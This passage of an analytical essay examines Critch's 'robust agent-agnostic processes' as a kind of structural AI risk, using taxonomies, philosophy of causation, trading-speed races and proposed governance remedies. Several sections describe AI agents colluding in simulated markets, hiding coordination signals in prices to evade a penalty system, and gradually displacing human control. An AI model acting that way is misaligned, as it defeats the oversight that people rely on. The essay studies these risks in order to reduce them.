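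Jedlička's alternative starts from how people interpret events. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, people may react to what they expect from AI long before it harms them, by forming movements, splitting over what to do, or demanding laws. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that a technological threshold is approaching. The pauses of 2026 fit his view because they came before any catastrophe of the kind these scenarios describe, although most of them were short and followed security incidents.

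The objection is strong against any forecast of a smooth decline, but weaker against the conclusion that people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken resistance by supplying powerful tools for swaying public opinion and by creating economic dependence that makes change harder. In the third version of the Production Web, opposition fails partly because people already depend on the firms.

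Expectations can also speed a technology up. In Jedlička's own history of weapons, for example, the success of the atomic bomb convinced politicians that scientists could decide wars, and large sums flowed into research with military uses. Governments that expect AI to be decisive may likewise spend more on it while their citizens protest.

Whether resistance succeeds depends on its strength and timing. In the earlier example, unchecked firms grow at 10 per cent a year and checked firms at 6 per cent. Suppose protests, boycotts and new rules slow the unchecked firms. This pressure grows as those firms become more prominent, but weakens as more people come to depend on them. A simple formula for the reduction in their growth is 20 × u × (1 − u) percentage points, where u is their share of the economy. The reduction is 1.8 points when they hold a tenth of the economy, 5 points when they hold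 half, and 1.8 points again when they hold nine tenths.

Unchecked firms that start with a tenth of the economy then grow to 28 per cent and stay there, because at that share the pressure cancels their 4-point advantage. With a formula half as strong, the pressure never exceeds 2.5 points and they take over, only more slowly. Timing matters because even under the stronger formula, the pressure is too weak once their share passes 72 per cent. Without any resistance, they would reach that share in about 85 years. If the public reacted at any time before then, it would bring them to 28 per cent, but the same reaction a few years later would fail.

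## Is this a real third kind of risk?

Runaway feedback enlarges a disturbance, and a group agent looks for new ways to reach its goal. Competition among firms can correct disturbances without having a goal, so RAAPs may seem to be a third kind of risk. They could fall between mindless loops and agents, or replaceability could be a separate dimension, which both loops and agents can have or lack. A more sceptical view is that "agent-agnostic" is only a way of describing events, so no event is a RAAP in itself.

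### Midway between a loop and an agent

The idea of a line has some support. An industry steers its course more than a landslide does but plans less than a company does. It can also move along the line, as the ten managers would by signing an enforceable contract.

But a line ranks things by one property, and two matter here: how well something finds new means when blocked, and whether it carries on when the people in it are replaced. The second doesn't rise or fall steadily with the first. A competitive race and a firm both carry on with new members, though the race is poor at finding new means and the firm is good at it. Granovetter's crowd, in which each person joins a riot once enough others have and these thresholds are evenly spread, is also poor at finding new means, but replacing one person can end the riot. A woman restoring her grandfather's boat is good at finding new means, but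 if a stranger takes over, the boat will probably rot.

So we can't use a process's place on the line between loop and agent to tell whether new members would change the outcome. Critch's doubts about targeting particular companies or AI systems depend on that question. The line is still useful for judging how long an obstacle will hold.

### Two properties in one table

Treating replaceability as a separate dimension gives four combinations.

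| | Keeps to the same means when blocked | Changes its means when blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome survives replacing members** | A competitive race | A firm |
| **Outcome depends on its members** | Granovetter's evenly spread crowd | One person's project |

The definition of a RAAP covers the whole top row, including firms with ordinary goals. The Production Web belongs in the top left cell, where the outcome persists even if the participants are replaced and nobody has a policy to change. That cell may well contain a distinct kind of process, but "RAAP" is too broad a name for it.

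The placement of the race between AI developers is the most disputed. In the simulated market from "Agent Bazaar", when customers compared three prices, whether firms went bankrupt depended on which language model ran them, so that market belongs in the bottom row. The AI developers' pauses in 2026 were too short to show which row their race belongs in. The column is also disputable if planning by investors and central banks counts as part of competition.

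The crowd moves up a row if two people hold each threshold from 0 to 49, because replacing any one person then doesn't stop the riot. Its column is correct only within Granovetter's model, since real rioters who meet a police line may try the next street. Few people would deny that firms change their means, but a restaurant that closes when its chef leaves depends on one person, so it belongs in the bottom row.

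Even one person's project can move to a different row if we describe its outcome differently. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay containing much the same theory that Darwin published the next year in *On the Origin of Species*. Nobody else would have written that book, but without Darwin, biologists would still have learned about natural selection from Wallace.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also separates properties that other classifications combine. It describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including intent, whether one agent or several are involved, and whether the path to harm is a simple chain or involves feedback. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, which seems to fit the Production Web.

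However, replaceability isn't among the seven dimensions, and the "multi-agent" label doesn't capture it. Chin applies that label to harms whose cause nobody can trace to a single agent. Granovetter's evenly spread crowd fits that description but fails the replacement test. The 2010 Flash Crash, Chin's historical precedent for gradual loss of control, probably fails it too.

### One death, two explanations

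Darwin's case supports the view that "agent-agnostic" is a property of descriptions, and philosophers of explanation have examined the same problem. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel asks why a fox ate a particular rabbit. One answer is that the rabbit came within reach of that fox at a certain moment, and another is that there were many foxes. Garfinkel argues that these answer different questions. The encounter explains why this fox ate the rabbit at that time and place, while the number of foxes explains why the rabbit died rather than survived.

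The second explanation works when there are many foxes. Suppose each of 20 foxes has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching the rabbit this month. The rabbit then has an 88 per cent chance of being caught. Removing one fox lowers this to 86 per cent, and removing ten lowers it to 65 per cent. With only two foxes, the chance is 19 per cent, and removing one nearly halves it. Similarly, a single careful team matters more in a race between two AI developers than in a race among five.

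Garfinkel's fox example, like the example of the coin-tossing firms, doesn't depend on a control loop, so it supports the "agent-agnostic" part of Critch's term but not the "robust" part.

It can seem odd to say that competitive pressure destroyed humanity, because pressure doesn't take actions such as signing contracts or building factories. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's "Program Explanation" (1990) addresses a similar problem. In one of its examples, water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules broke the glass, but the temperature made it practically certain that some molecules or other would hit it hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" for the crack, much as software ensures that a computer's circuits do something without being one of the circuits.

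On this reading, managers automate the offices, and competition ensures that some manager will. Jackson and Pettit think both levels of explanation are worth having. An explanation in terms of molecules gives the actual history, and one in terms of temperature shows how many other histories would have ended the same way. This fits Critch's view that his agent-focused and agent-agnostic accounts are complementary. But competition does not always ensure an outcome, and it did not in "Agent Bazaar" when customers compared three prices.

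A third approach is to look for what would change the outcome. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward treats one thing as a cause of another if changing the first from outside would change the second. Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) use this idea to choose between levels of explanation, with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's being red made the difference, not its being scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson tile but not at a blue one. If the pigeon had been trained to peck only at scarlet things, the tile's being scarlet would have made the difference instead.

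On this account, structure makes the difference if the outcome would still happen with different agents but wouldn't happen if the structure changed. The replacement test checks only the first condition.

Suppose software does a firm's accounts for a twentieth of a clerk's wage. Every firm in a competitive market would buy it, under almost any manager. A monopoly would buy it too, to save money. Automation is agent-agnostic here because the software is cheap, not because firms compete.

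Every version of the Production Web story includes competitive pressure, so comparing the versions can't show that competition causes humans to lose control, even if readers find all of them plausible. To show that, Critch would need another version with the same technology and little competition, in which humans kept control.

The pigeon example also shows that the descriptive view is partly right. Which outcome people choose to explain depends on what they care about, but once they have chosen, it is a matter of fact whether other agents would have produced the same outcome. A claim that something is agent-agnostic therefore has to name the outcome and say which replacement agents are allowed. A single war isn't agent-agnostic in itself, though it may be true that these threats make war likely this century, whoever governs.

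*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) similarly treats structural risk as a perspective that draws attention to how risks depend on one another. A perspective can still be inaccurate, as when it treats firms as replaceable in a market where they aren't.

### Harm without a culprit

Social theorists described harm without a culprit long before anyone worried about automated firms. In "Violence, Peace, and Peace Research" (1969), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung counted as violence anything that avoidably keeps people's lives worse than they could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century wasn't violence, because hardly anything could have prevented it, but the same death is violence in a world with the medicine to prevent it. Galtung called violence personal if somebody commits it and structural if nobody does.

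Galtung thought structural violence was more stable over time than personal violence, which is close to what Critch means by "robust". But he defined it by the gap between the lives people have and the lives they could have, without asking whether the gap would be as wide if other people held the same positions. If a hospital turned poor patients away under a rule its director could repeal, the resulting deaths would presumably count as structural violence, but a new director might end them within a week.

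The economist Kenneth Boulding objected in "Twelve Friendly Quarrels with Johan Galtung" (1977) that the processes that create poverty are very unlike those that create violence, and that calling both violence makes it harder to see what would reduce either. Chin mentions an argument that AI could cause "structural violence" if most people stopped reasoning for themselves and a minority didn't. Boulding's objection seems to apply to this argument, since the remedy for lazy thinking probably has little in common with the remedy for assault.

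The political philosopher Iris Marion Young's concept of structural injustice is closer to a RAAP. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find another she can afford near her work. The people Sandy deals with break no laws, and some are kind to her, but she still faces homelessness. Young argues that many people pursuing their own aims within accepted rules have together produced a housing market that puts people like Sandy at risk of losing their homes.

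The replacement test gives different results for Sandy and for the market. A more generous landlord could have kept her housed. But if ten families are competing for nine affordable flats, a more generous landlord can only change which family goes without a home.

Young argued that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it, but doesn't deserve blame for having followed the accepted rules. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that people who have a duty to help change an unjust arrangement and do nothing for years are to blame for that inaction. Her objection also applies to an AI company that defends a risky release by saying that a rival would have done the same. Even if that is true, it doesn't excuse the company for never trying to change the rules that made it true.

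*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that existing rules on responsibility and liability are poorly suited to interacting AI agents. It describes systems of these agents as black boxes with two layers, one inside each agent and one in the interactions among them.

Harm without a culprit can also develop within one organisation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI developers may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice", and that a company can complete every safety process and still drift. If so, a firm can occupy two cells of the table at once, changing its means in pursuit of profit while its standards slip without anyone aiming for that. The paper looks for a common pattern in three past technological disasters, so it can't show how often organisations with the same pattern avoided disaster.

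### Where the taxonomies put structural risk

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) still divided AI risks into accident, misuse and structural risks, so structural risk was literally a third kind. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

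This is very nearly a replacement test for a single agent, and it leaves open what happens if two or three agents change together.

Later in the same paper, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks differently, as unintended harms whose causes last long enough that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. They cite Critch among their sources for gradual loss of control. The slow versions of the Production Web fit this description, but the fast version, which takes little more than a year, fits it badly. A sudden crash that no single trader could have prevented is structural under the first description but perhaps not under the second.

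Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and leave gaps, so they aren't a categorisation. They group risks by the remedies that might work, which is one reason they set structural risks aside. These risks often need new norms or institutions, and each may need its own solution, so a developer can do little about them beyond providing better alignment techniques. Their examples range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to the ethical treatment of AI systems that might be conscious. Boulding's complaint applies to this list as well, because it looks more like a place for whatever the other three areas leave out than a single kind of risk.

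Narrower taxonomies come closer to Critch's idea. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) has a category of "limit risks", in which interacting systems converge on a stable, self-reinforcing bad course. This is essentially a control loop, although the definition doesn't mention replacing the participants. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) puts multi-agent risks in a separate class because some of them don't exist when agents act alone. Its examples include collusion, which may well depend on which agents are colluding.

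Regulators have no agreed category for this kind of risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that no legal instrument requires a classification of risks from compound AI systems, in which every component can comply with the rules while the combination behaves unsafely. Older classifications sort harms by who caused them and whether they were intentional, and some harms fit that scheme poorly. When *The AI risk repository* (2024) sorted published descriptions of risk this way, loss of human agency appeared under both human and AI causes, and as both intentional and unintentional.

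### What the sceptics get right

A commenter on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* agreed that Critch had shown that important problems can have little to do with agency, but still thought that "the bulk of the problem IS about agency" and that the post distracted readers from it. This disagreement is about priorities, so a reader can accept every distinction in the table and still agree with the commenter.

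The commenter would be right if the most likely catastrophe were one capable AI system that found a way around every obstacle to a bad goal. Such a system belongs in the bottom right cell with the woman and her boat. Replacing it with a well-aligned system would change the outcome, and how firms compete would matter much less. Critch guessed in 2021 that a race to the bottom between cultures was about three times as likely to end in disaster, but neither he nor the commenter had data.

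Another sceptical position is that structure only makes other risks worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 experts, includes multi-agent risks as a subdomain, and one participant called them "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right. A second participant suspected that they could be a key way in which people lose control, as millions of agents produce behaviour that nobody foresaw. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* allows for both views, since alongside other risks it includes "meta-risks", which do no harm alone but combine or transfer simpler risks.

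A catalyst for other risks can matter as much as a separate kind of risk. Suppose misuse would bring a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe and misalignment 6 per cent, that the two never coincide, and that a race doubles both. The race never causes a catastrophe by itself, so it would not appear on a list of causes. But ending it would cut the total risk from 20 per cent to 10, a reduction as large as removing both misuse and misalignment would bring if there were no race. Structure could therefore be the best thing to change even if the participant is right that it is not a third kind of risk.

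The sceptics' best evidence is that so little has happened. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study of about 177,000 tools for AI agents, Stein (2026) wrote that structural risks from agents "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". Stein's examples are automated withdrawals that set off a bank run and agents that flood emergency phone lines. Such events are becoming more feasible, since the share of use going to tools that let agents act directly, such as by editing files or sending money, rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026. But this increase reflects what agents could do and isn't evidence of harm.

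Stein wrote before July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. That attack came from interaction among agents. But it probably isn't a structural harm by Google DeepMind's definition, because the agents all belonged to one company, which could have stopped them with better isolation.

Stein's examples also show that a risk can be structural without always being agent-agnostic. Suppose each of a bank's 100 customers has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing their savings on a given day. If they decide independently, about five withdraw on a typical day and the bank copes. If 100 copies of one AI agent decide for them and always act together, all 100 withdraw on one day in 20. The bank's rules are the same in both cases, so replacing people with AI agents causes the run. Once the copies are in place, replacing one of them changes almost nothing, so the run is agent-agnostic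 in that comparison but not in the comparison with people.

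## What interventions does the idea suggest, and have any worked?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch pairs two remedies, changing what agents want and reducing the pressure on them to compete. Reducing that pressure could mean changing what firms earn, which firms survive, or what everyone expects others to do. These measures have different drawbacks and fail in different ways.

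| What changes | Example in an industry that is dropping human checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The members | Developers build every firm's software to insist on the checks | Every developer has to take part, including the developers of later firms |
| Payoffs | The government taxes firms that skip the checks | Inspectors have to find the skippers |
| Entry and replacement | The state rescues careful firms that lose money | Badly run firms survive too |
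| Everybody's expectations | All firms agree to restore the checks on the same day | Organisers have to persuade everyone first |

In the ten-firm industry, where a check costs 4, one firm that skips it can undo the effect of the other nine firms' good preferences. Even if all ten had good preferences, the first newcomer without them would bring skipping back. Good preferences are a stronger remedy where caution is profitable, as it was for the price-holding firms that Karten and colleagues trained. They would also be a stronger remedy if well-aligned systems could reach binding agreements by themselves, as Kosoy expected.

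A levy of 5 on skipping is enough if the government always collects it. If inspectors catch only half the skippers, the average penalty is 2.50 and skipping is still profitable. A levy above 8 makes skipping unprofitable on average, but firms may still skip because they copy the top earner. When several firms skip, the top earner is usually a skipper that the inspectors missed. A levy also applies only within a government's borders, a limit that lets the automated companies escape strict rules in the third version of the Production Web.

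Rescuing careful firms weakens the loop that removes them. If a firm closed only once every ten periods, skipping would take 90 periods to spread from one firm to the whole industry, instead of nine. Rescues would therefore delay the spread without preventing it.

Changing everybody's expectations at once can work well if nobody then has a reason to go back. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early on 3 September 1967. A driver who switched a day early would have caused a crash, but once everybody had switched, nobody gained by switching back. Each of the ten firms would have a reason to stop checking, so a joint promise to check would break down unless they enforced it. Joint appeals to slow AI development have the same problem if each company gains by speeding up again.

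All of these calculations are for an invented industry. The race for speed in financial trading is a rare real case in which economists identified the structure that produced a wasteful competition, proposed a different one, and could measure what happened where the rules changed.

### A prize that competition didn't shrink

Most stock exchanges use a continuous order book, handling orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index trades in Chicago and a fund that tracks the same index trades near New York. When the price jumps in Chicago, the New York price is briefly out of date, and the first trader to act can buy at the old price. The profit comes from other people's delay, so traders call this latency arbitrage, or "sniping".

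Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, followed this pair of prices from 2005 to 2011. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the median profit per unit traded hardly changed. Competition normally shrinks an easy profit, but here it only raised the speed a firm needed to win. In 2010 Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable that cut the round trip for data between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable was soon obsolete, according to Budish (2023) in *Viewpoint*.

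This happens because the exchange processes simultaneous orders one at a time. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news. One has offered shares at a price that is now too low, so it rushes to cancel while the other nine rush to buy. Nine times in ten, the exchange will process a buyer's message first, and the firm that offered the shares will lose money even though it was as fast and well informed as the others.

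To see who pays, suppose investors trade one share at a time, 90 times an hour, and news moves the share's value by 10 cents ten times an hour. One firm offers to buy for 1 cent less than the value and to sell for 1 cent more, so it takes 90 cents an hour from investors. Each time news arrives, anyone who takes the firm's old offer gains 9 cents.

| Firms in the race | Quoting firm's losses to the others | Quoting firm keeps | Each other firm earns | Investors pay |
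|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 90 |

In both rows the quoting firm does exactly as well as its rivals, so no firm wants to change places and the margin settles at 1 cent. The number of firms affects how they divide the 90 cents but not how much investors pay. In Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, firms keep joining until the cost of fast equipment uses up the prize, so investors pay for all of the equipment. Within the model, the race is a clear RAAP, because replacing one fast firm with another, or adding seven more, doesn't change the cost to investors.

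Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed changing the exchange's rules instead. In their "frequent batch auction", an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the trades at a single price. The quoting firm would normally have time to cancel its old offer. If it didn't, the other nine firms would have to bid against one another for the share until its price reached the new value. The quoting firm would lose nothing, and being a millionth of a second faster would rarely matter.

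### What the London records show

The model would matter little if such races were rare. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how common they are. Ordinary market data record only messages that change the order book, so they omit messages that arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including those that failed.

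They found an average of 537 races a day per share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. In about 4 per cent of races, small random delays in the exchange's computers let a message win even though it arrived slightly after the loser's.

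The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races amounted to a charge of 0.0053 per cent on all other trading. Investors paid just over 0.03 per cent in trading costs, so ending the races would cut those costs by about 17 per cent. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets. Economists can therefore measure competitive pressure, though these figures don't determine how much of it is tolerable.

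The same six firms accounted for 82 per cent of race wins and 87 per cent of race losses, as one would expect if any of them could take another's place. But nine weeks of records can't confirm this, because doing so would require seeing what happened after one of the firms left.

### What happened when exchanges changed the rules

Until 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large stock market that relied mainly on batch auctions, which it held every five seconds. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading. This was the reverse of the change Budish and his co-authors wanted, but it tests the same claim.

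Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 large Taiwanese shares with similar shares in South Korea, where the trading rules did not change. Quoting firms' losses from prices moving against them just after a trade rose by 36 per cent in Taiwan relative to Korea. Reversing a rise of that size would cut these losses by 27 per cent, close to the 31 per cent that Aquilina and colleagues attribute to races in London.

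Investors' total trading costs rose by much less, about 5 per cent, because the part that covers quoting firms' overheads and profits fell by 11 per cent. That part may have fallen because these firms could now adjust their holdings at any moment. For less heavily traded shares, the two effects cancelled out. Prices did not become clearly more or less accurate.

The switch also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Indriawan and colleagues left February, March and April 2020 out of their main comparison, and their results were similar when they included those months. The comparison with Korea also helps separate the switch's effects from the pandemic's, because both places faced the outbreak early and responded in similar ways.

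Citadel Securities, a large trading firm that makes its money by quoting prices, drew the opposite conclusion. Its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) treats the Taiwanese switch as an ideal opportunity to compare the two systems. The Trade reports that the firm found narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, steadier prices and higher trading volumes after the switch. Indriawan and colleagues also found higher volumes, but wider gaps. Their result deserves more weight because Citadel Securities has a commercial interest in continuous trading, but a single switch in a single market leaves room for doubt.

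Taiwan's five-second auctions were also 50 times as long as the ones Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market worked better as Taiwan shortened its auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Haas and Zoican (2016), in *Discrete or continuous trading?*, argue on theoretical grounds that auctions can raise trading costs unless they are either very frequent or very infrequent. No large exchange has yet replaced continuous trading with auctions every tenth of a second.

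In the United States, Cboe, an exchange company, runs auctions of that length on one of its smaller exchanges. They do not interrupt continuous trading, according to a regulatory notice on govinfo, the US government's document service, so traders can keep racing there. The auctions are growing quickly but are still tiny. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2025) puts their turnover for September 2025 at $81.1 million. The whole US market averaged $1.1 trillion a day that year, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*, so it handles about as much money in two seconds as the auctions did that month.

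Auctions are a little more common in Europe. Before the US launch, Cboe's European auctions handled about 2.4 per cent of the value traded on the region's exchanges, according to Markets Media's *Cboe US Periodic Auction to Combat Off Exchange Volumes*. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) links the auctions' growth to limits that regulators placed on "dark" trading, where traders hide their orders. It found that the auctions reduced quoting firms' losses, as the theory predicts, but that this benefit was smaller than the harm the limits did to the market.

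Some exchanges have tried a speed bump, a short delay on certain orders that gives quoting firms time to update their prices. The US exchange IEX has delayed orders by 350 millionths of a second since regulators approved it in 2016, and its share of trading has stayed small. In 2015 Alpha, an exchange in Toronto, began delaying many incoming orders by one to three thousandths of a second. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and their co-authors concluded that firms quoting prices on Alpha earned more but trading costs rose across the Canadian market. Bank of Canada researchers who studied the same change found no evidence of higher costs across the market. Neither study found that the delay made trading cheaper for everybody.

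The race has therefore continued, although economists proposed a detailed remedy more than a decade ago. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, explain why exchanges don't adopt it. Competition keeps their trading fees low, and they make their profits by selling speed, through products such as fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own. An exchange that ended the race would lose that income. Indriawan and colleagues add that exchanges earn more when trading volume rises, and races produce a lot of it.

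So the people who could change the structure are under competitive pressure too. A reformer who took over one exchange would lose money to the others, just as a careful firm does in the ten-firm industry. A regulator could bind every exchange at once, but Aquilina and colleagues report that regulators don't broadly agree on what to do. Competition among exchanges can't fully explain the use of continuous trading, though, since Taiwan's exchange had little competition and still gave up batch auctions. Taipei Times (2020) reports that the exchange expected continuous trading to be more efficient and to give investors more information before they traded.

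### Processes that protect people

"Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, describes the regulatory markets that Critch endorsed. In their proposal, governments would decide what results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed. If one regulator closed or fell behind, another could take over its clients.

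Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. To prevent this, Clark and Hadfield propose that governments supervise the results, which should work reasonably well for frequent harms, such as minor self-driving car accidents.

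The scheme would work badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a good regulator keeps the risk of disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year and a lenient one lets it rise to 1 in 100. The lenient regulator has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and its clients will have saved money every year. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results, and so would need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them. The scheme would be compulsory, though, unlike the White House accord.

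High-reliability organisations are the protective example with the longest record. In 1987, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Carriers launch and land aircraft in a small space beside fuel and explosives. Their crews are young and move to other posts after a few years. Even so, the carriers in the study had few serious accidents.

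The routines that Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe don't depend on particular people. Several crew members watch the same landing, so one person's mistake rarely goes unnoticed. Any sailor on deck who sees a danger, even the lowest-ranking, must stop flight operations without asking a superior, and isn't punished for stopping them by mistake. This is a control loop in which any sailor's alarm is the signal and a halt is the correction. The Navy maintains it by constantly training newcomers. The researchers thought turnover might even help, because teaching the routines keeps people from becoming careless about them.

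The routines' contribution to safety is uncertain. The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so their studies can't show how many organisations with similar routines had serious accidents. An AI company that let any employee halt a training run would also risk losing customers to rivals, which the Navy doesn't risk when a carrier stops landings. Even perfect reliability within each firm wouldn't prevent the Production Web, because companies that never had an accident could still together deprive people of land and water.

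In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training can't guarantee good behaviour once AI agents interact, because agents that seem well aligned alone may drift into collusion together. They propose governing the group while it operates, through a "governance graph" that sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties or rewards, and how officials record and review evidence. They aim to make following the rules each agent's most profitable choice, so the intervention mainly changes payoffs.

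A companion paper tested the idea on language-model agents that decide how much to sell in a shared market. Under ordinary incentives, the agents colluded severely in about half the runs. A rule against collusion in their instructions made no reliable difference. With a governance graph that penalised signs of coordination, severe collusion fell to about 6 per cent of runs. The experiment also works as a replacement test for a protective structure, because it used six combinations of models, some from different companies. The benefit did not depend on one model, at least on average.

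The experiment favours the enforcers, though, because the system can see every sale in a small simulated market, and no agent can move to another market or lobby for softer rules. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide signals to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions. An agent that learned to do this would collude without triggering a penalty, and the graph would then reward the agents that hid their collusion best. Real enforcers could also face the pressures that keep exchanges from changing their rules.

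### Who answers for harm that nobody intended?

Penalties only work if there is someone to penalize. *TASRA* (2023), by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, addresses this problem. It classifies large-scale risks from AI by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they intend it. One category, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from technology with so many makers and users that nobody in particular is accountable for it. Its examples include the Flash Crash of 2010 and the Production Web.

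Some of this harm breaks no law. *A Criminology of Machines* distinguishes conduct by AI agents that is merely deviant, conduct that breaks a rule, and conduct that is a crime. Two agents that distort prices in an online market without breaking any explicit law are only deviant. Nobody could be prosecuted for this, but regulators might take it as a warning that something worse could follow.

One remedy is to make whoever holds a particular role answerable for a certain kind of harm. Britain adopted this approach in banking after the financial crisis. Since 2016 its banks have had to name a senior manager for each major area of their business, and a manager who doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent failures there can be fined personally. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't reach their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's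 former chief information officer £81,620 for not managing its suppliers properly, even though nobody had intended the failure and he had already left the post.

Such a duty suits a RAAP because it stays in place when people leave, but it has to fall on someone who can change the outcome. A manager can take reasonable steps to keep a computer system running, but no trading firm could have ended the race for speed, so a duty on each firm to end it would be unfair and useless. In that race, the duty has to fall on the exchanges, which write the rules, and the regulators, who can impose the same rules on every exchange.

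Blaming the structure need not excuse the people who maintain it. The replacement test shows what would have happened with somebody else in the role, not that the person who held it behaved well. Nussbaum's point about inaction also applies, since a firm with little choice about racing still chooses what it tells the public and what it asks of regulators. In 2016 the head of a lobby group for high-speed traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth", though London records from 2015 show about one race a minute in each leading share.

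Critch's claim doesn't require excusing such conduct, since his first remedy is about what agents want. But looking for replaceable roles can draw attention to the thousands of people who carry out a process and away from the few who could change its rules.
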